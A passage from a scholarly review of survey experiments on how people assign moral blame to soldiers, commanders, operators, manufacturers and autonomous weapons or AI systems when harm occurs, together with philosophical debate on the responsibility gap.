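McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024), asked some respondents to judge soldiers who had caused harm themselves, and others to judge soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots that caused identical harm. They also compared drivers with users of self-driving cars. In both settings, people blamed the human less when the machine had caused the harm.

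As the soldier or driver became less involved in the harm, or did not know about the programming that led to it, respondents shifted some of the blame from that person to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. Walsh's result is similar, except that the leaders in that study kept their share of the responsibility.

### More blame for a general

Kneer and Christen found the opposite for a person higher up the chain of command. In their story, adapted from Sparrow, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

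Respondents in the United States (103), Japan (87) and Germany (117) rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility on separate seven-point scales. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, by 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. In the United States and Germany, the general's average rating was clearly above the scale's midpoint only when the pilot was an AI.

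By contrast, respondents held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The two shifts roughly offset each other. In a 2023 draft, Kneer and Christen reported that the average rating of pilot and general together differed by 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant. With about 150 people in each group, the true difference could still be as large as 0.4.

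Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse those higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. Their own data show the reverse for the general, who gets more blame when an AI replaces the pilot. The remark makes more sense as a comparison between two people, because respondents held the general who sent the AI less responsible than they held Woods. The human blamed most in the AI story therefore gets less blame than the human blamed most in the pilot story.

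### Blame for the machine itself

Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* (2024) has the result closest to the 2022 finding. In its third study, 282 people recruited through Prolific read about a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. A commanding officer ordered a technical operator to deploy an armed humanoid robot. The robot fired its machine gun in circumstances that the story left unclear, and a civilian girl later died of her wounds. Half of the respondents read that the robot had advanced sensors, navigation and target tracking and needed less human oversight, while the rest read about a simpler model.

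| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Simpler robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Technical operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Only the change for the robot was significant. A rough estimate from Dawtry and Callan's standard deviations puts the 95% confidence interval for each human at about 0.4 points either side of the measured change. That rules out a large shift for the officer, but a fall of about half a point for the operator is still possible.

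Their first study measured human blame more precisely, though outside the military. Each of 145 people read descriptions of eight accidents, drawn from 24 settings such as factories and hospitals, and judged the manager responsible for safety. When the machine was called an "autonomous robot", people blamed it 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale. They blamed the manager only 0.03 points more (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). This is good evidence that people can blame a machine more without blaming the responsible human less. However, the researchers changed only the machine's label, and a manager who looks after safety is in a different position from an officer who orders an attack.

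In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum told respondents that a drone protecting a convoy near Mosul had attacked a car carrying four armed people and also killed five children playing near the road. The drone was either human-operated or autonomous. Among 239 staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence, blame on a scale from 0 to 100 was 23 for the human-operated drone and 15 to 18 for two versions of the autonomous one. Among 294 civilians recruited online, it was 29 for the human-operated drone and about 50 for the autonomous ones.

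The study can't show whether human blame stays the same, because respondents rated the statement "The drone is to blame for the action" and nobody asked them about the pilot or the commander. Their ratings also don't establish that defence staff blame humans more and civilians blame them less. The defence staff may have taken "the drone" to include its crew, while the civilians may have meant the machine.

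*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) measured blame of both humans and machines in three studies with 628 people. In its stories, set in driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. Respondents blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more respondents blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

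Meier and colleagues described a human and a machine working side by side, which may explain why their result differs from Dawtry and Callan's, where the officer was blamed no less when the robot was blamed more. If two drivers collide and one ran a red light, the other has a good excuse. An officer who sends a robot on a raid can't use the robot's mistake as an excuse in the same way, because the officer chose to send it.

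### Why do the results differ?

The human's job changed with autonomy in some of these experiments and stayed the same in others.

| Experiment | Human judged | What greater autonomy changed | Blame of that human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwald and colleagues | Drone operator | The machine took over more of the operator's control | Fell |
| McManus and colleagues | Soldier | A robot did the soldier's job | Fell |
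| Kneer and Christen | General | An AI replaced the human pilot | Rose |
| Dawtry and Callan | Officer and operator | The robot they deployed was more capable | No detectable change |
| Rosendorf and colleagues (2022) | Commanders and operators | The weapon did more of selecting and attacking the target | No detectable change |

People seem to blame someone less when a machine takes over that person's part in the killing, and to blame a superior more when the machine replaces a subordinate who would have taken much of the blame. The officer and operator in Dawtry and Callan's study had the same jobs in both versions of the scenario, and the blame they received barely changed.

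The evidence for this explanation is fairly good in cases where blame decreases, because McManus and colleagues varied the soldier's involvement within their own experiments. The explanation for the general is less certain, because Kneer and Christen's story was about a deliberate war crime while most of the other stories were about mistakes. The kind of wrong may therefore matter as well as the general's position.

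The 2022 result for operators does not fit well either. An operator has less to do as a weapon becomes more autonomous, so blame of operators should have fallen, as it did in Zwald and colleagues' study. Perhaps it did fall, but the 2022 experiment was too small to detect the change. Or the vignette may have given the operator a role in the strike that readers thought important at every level of autonomy.

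How much people blame the human also depends on what that human was supposed to do. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an earlier experiment in which a human pilot or an artificial agent either launched or cancelled a drone strike on terrorists that risked a child's life. People held the human pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. One possible reason is that launching looked like a soldier's duty. If so, replacing a pilot with a machine could raise or lower blame depending on whether the pilot was following orders.

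#### Whom respondents could blame

Blame of commanders may also stay high because researchers offer respondents nobody else to blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a study of blame and praise for authorities and their subordinates, raises this possibility. People who see harm look for a culprit, and if a survey names only one candidate, they may blame that one. A respondent in 2022 who really blamed the manufacturer might have given the commander a high rating because the survey offered no better option.

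However, letting people blame the machine is not enough to make them blame humans less. Dawtry and Callan's respondents could blame the robot, and they still did not blame the humans detectably less when it was more sophisticated. Those who blamed the robot more tended to blame the officer less, but the correlation was only −0.16, which accounts for under 3% of the variation. Kneer and Christen also let people blame the machine, and blame of the general still rose.

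Adding the manufacturer to the list of those who can be blamed might reduce the blame placed on the soldier or commander. Neither of those experiments asked about the people who built the machine, and McManus and colleagues found that much of the blame shifted from the soldier to them. Another human could plausibly draw blame away from a commander more easily than a robot does, but this remains conjecture. A proper test would give everyone the same story and randomly vary the list of people and machines they can blame.

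#### Separate ratings or a fixed total

Researchers can have respondents rate each party's blame separately or divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties. With separate ratings, every party can get the maximum. But if someone has 100 points to divide and gives the robot 20, only 80 are left for the humans, even if this person thinks the robot's involvement makes the commander no less guilty.

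Asking participants to divide a fixed total of blame could lower human blame through arithmetic alone. But McManus and colleagues used both a fixed total and separate ratings and found the same pattern with each, so the fixed total did not cause the fall in their experiments. The choice of method also can't explain why Kneer and Christen's results differ from Dawtry and Callan's, since both pairs used separate ratings.

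#### Whether the human could have foreseen the error

People appear to care what the human knew, since McManus and colleagues found that participants put less blame on humans who didn't know about the programming that caused the harm. It is less clear whether this explains the differences between experiments.

The 2022 respondents may have expected an autonomous weapon to make more mistakes, as Americans did in the 2023 article. If so, using it may have looked reckless, which could have offset the excuse that the commander had less control. Zwald and colleagues' respondents trusted the system's reliability almost as much when it was more autonomous, so they had less reason to see its use as reckless, and blame fell. This explanation fits both results, but it was devised after the fact and nobody has tested it. Researchers could test it by telling some respondents that the commander had been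 warned about the weapon's errors, and others that the weapon had passed every test.

### Do the people who get the blame deserve it?

Sparrow could accept every number in Kneer and Christen's study and still say that the respondents were being unfair to the general, while Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), could say that they were right. Nyholm argues that engineers and officers put a military robot into battle to add to what their own forces can do, so they are collaborating with it and bear significant responsibility. He thinks there might be a real responsibility gap if the robot had appeared out of nowhere and joined the battle. For him, the hard question is which of the people involved bears the most responsibility. He and Sparrow disagree about what control and collaboration require morally, which a survey can't settle.

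The experiments are more useful for testing philosophers' factual assumptions. Sparrow writes that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot. Many people evidently don't, although Dawtry and Callan's respondents rated even the more sophisticated robot's blame below the midpoint of the scale. This matters less to Sparrow's argument than it might seem, because people's willingness to blame a machine doesn't make it able to suffer punishment.

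John Danaher's argument depends more directly on psychology. As Kneer and Christen explain, Danaher thinks that people want to punish someone for a wrongful harm, and that they will look for a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen's respondents did assign substantial responsibility to the AI and its general together, which fits the first of these claims. People may also make the opposite mistake and let a guilty person off by blaming the robot, and Danaher worries that manufacturers or users could encourage this. Participants in Zwald and colleagues' experiments blamed operators less, which could be an example of that mistake or a fair response to the operator's smaller role. We can't tell which without deciding how much blame the operator deserved.

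Public attitudes are more directly relevant to the practical proposal that commanders should answer for whatever their machines do. According to *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, a reply to Nyholm, Danaher doubts that such a strict rule would match people's judgments of who deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen's results suggest that the public might accept the rule for a general who sends out an AI pilot, but Zwald and colleagues' results suggest that people would be less willing to see an operator punished.
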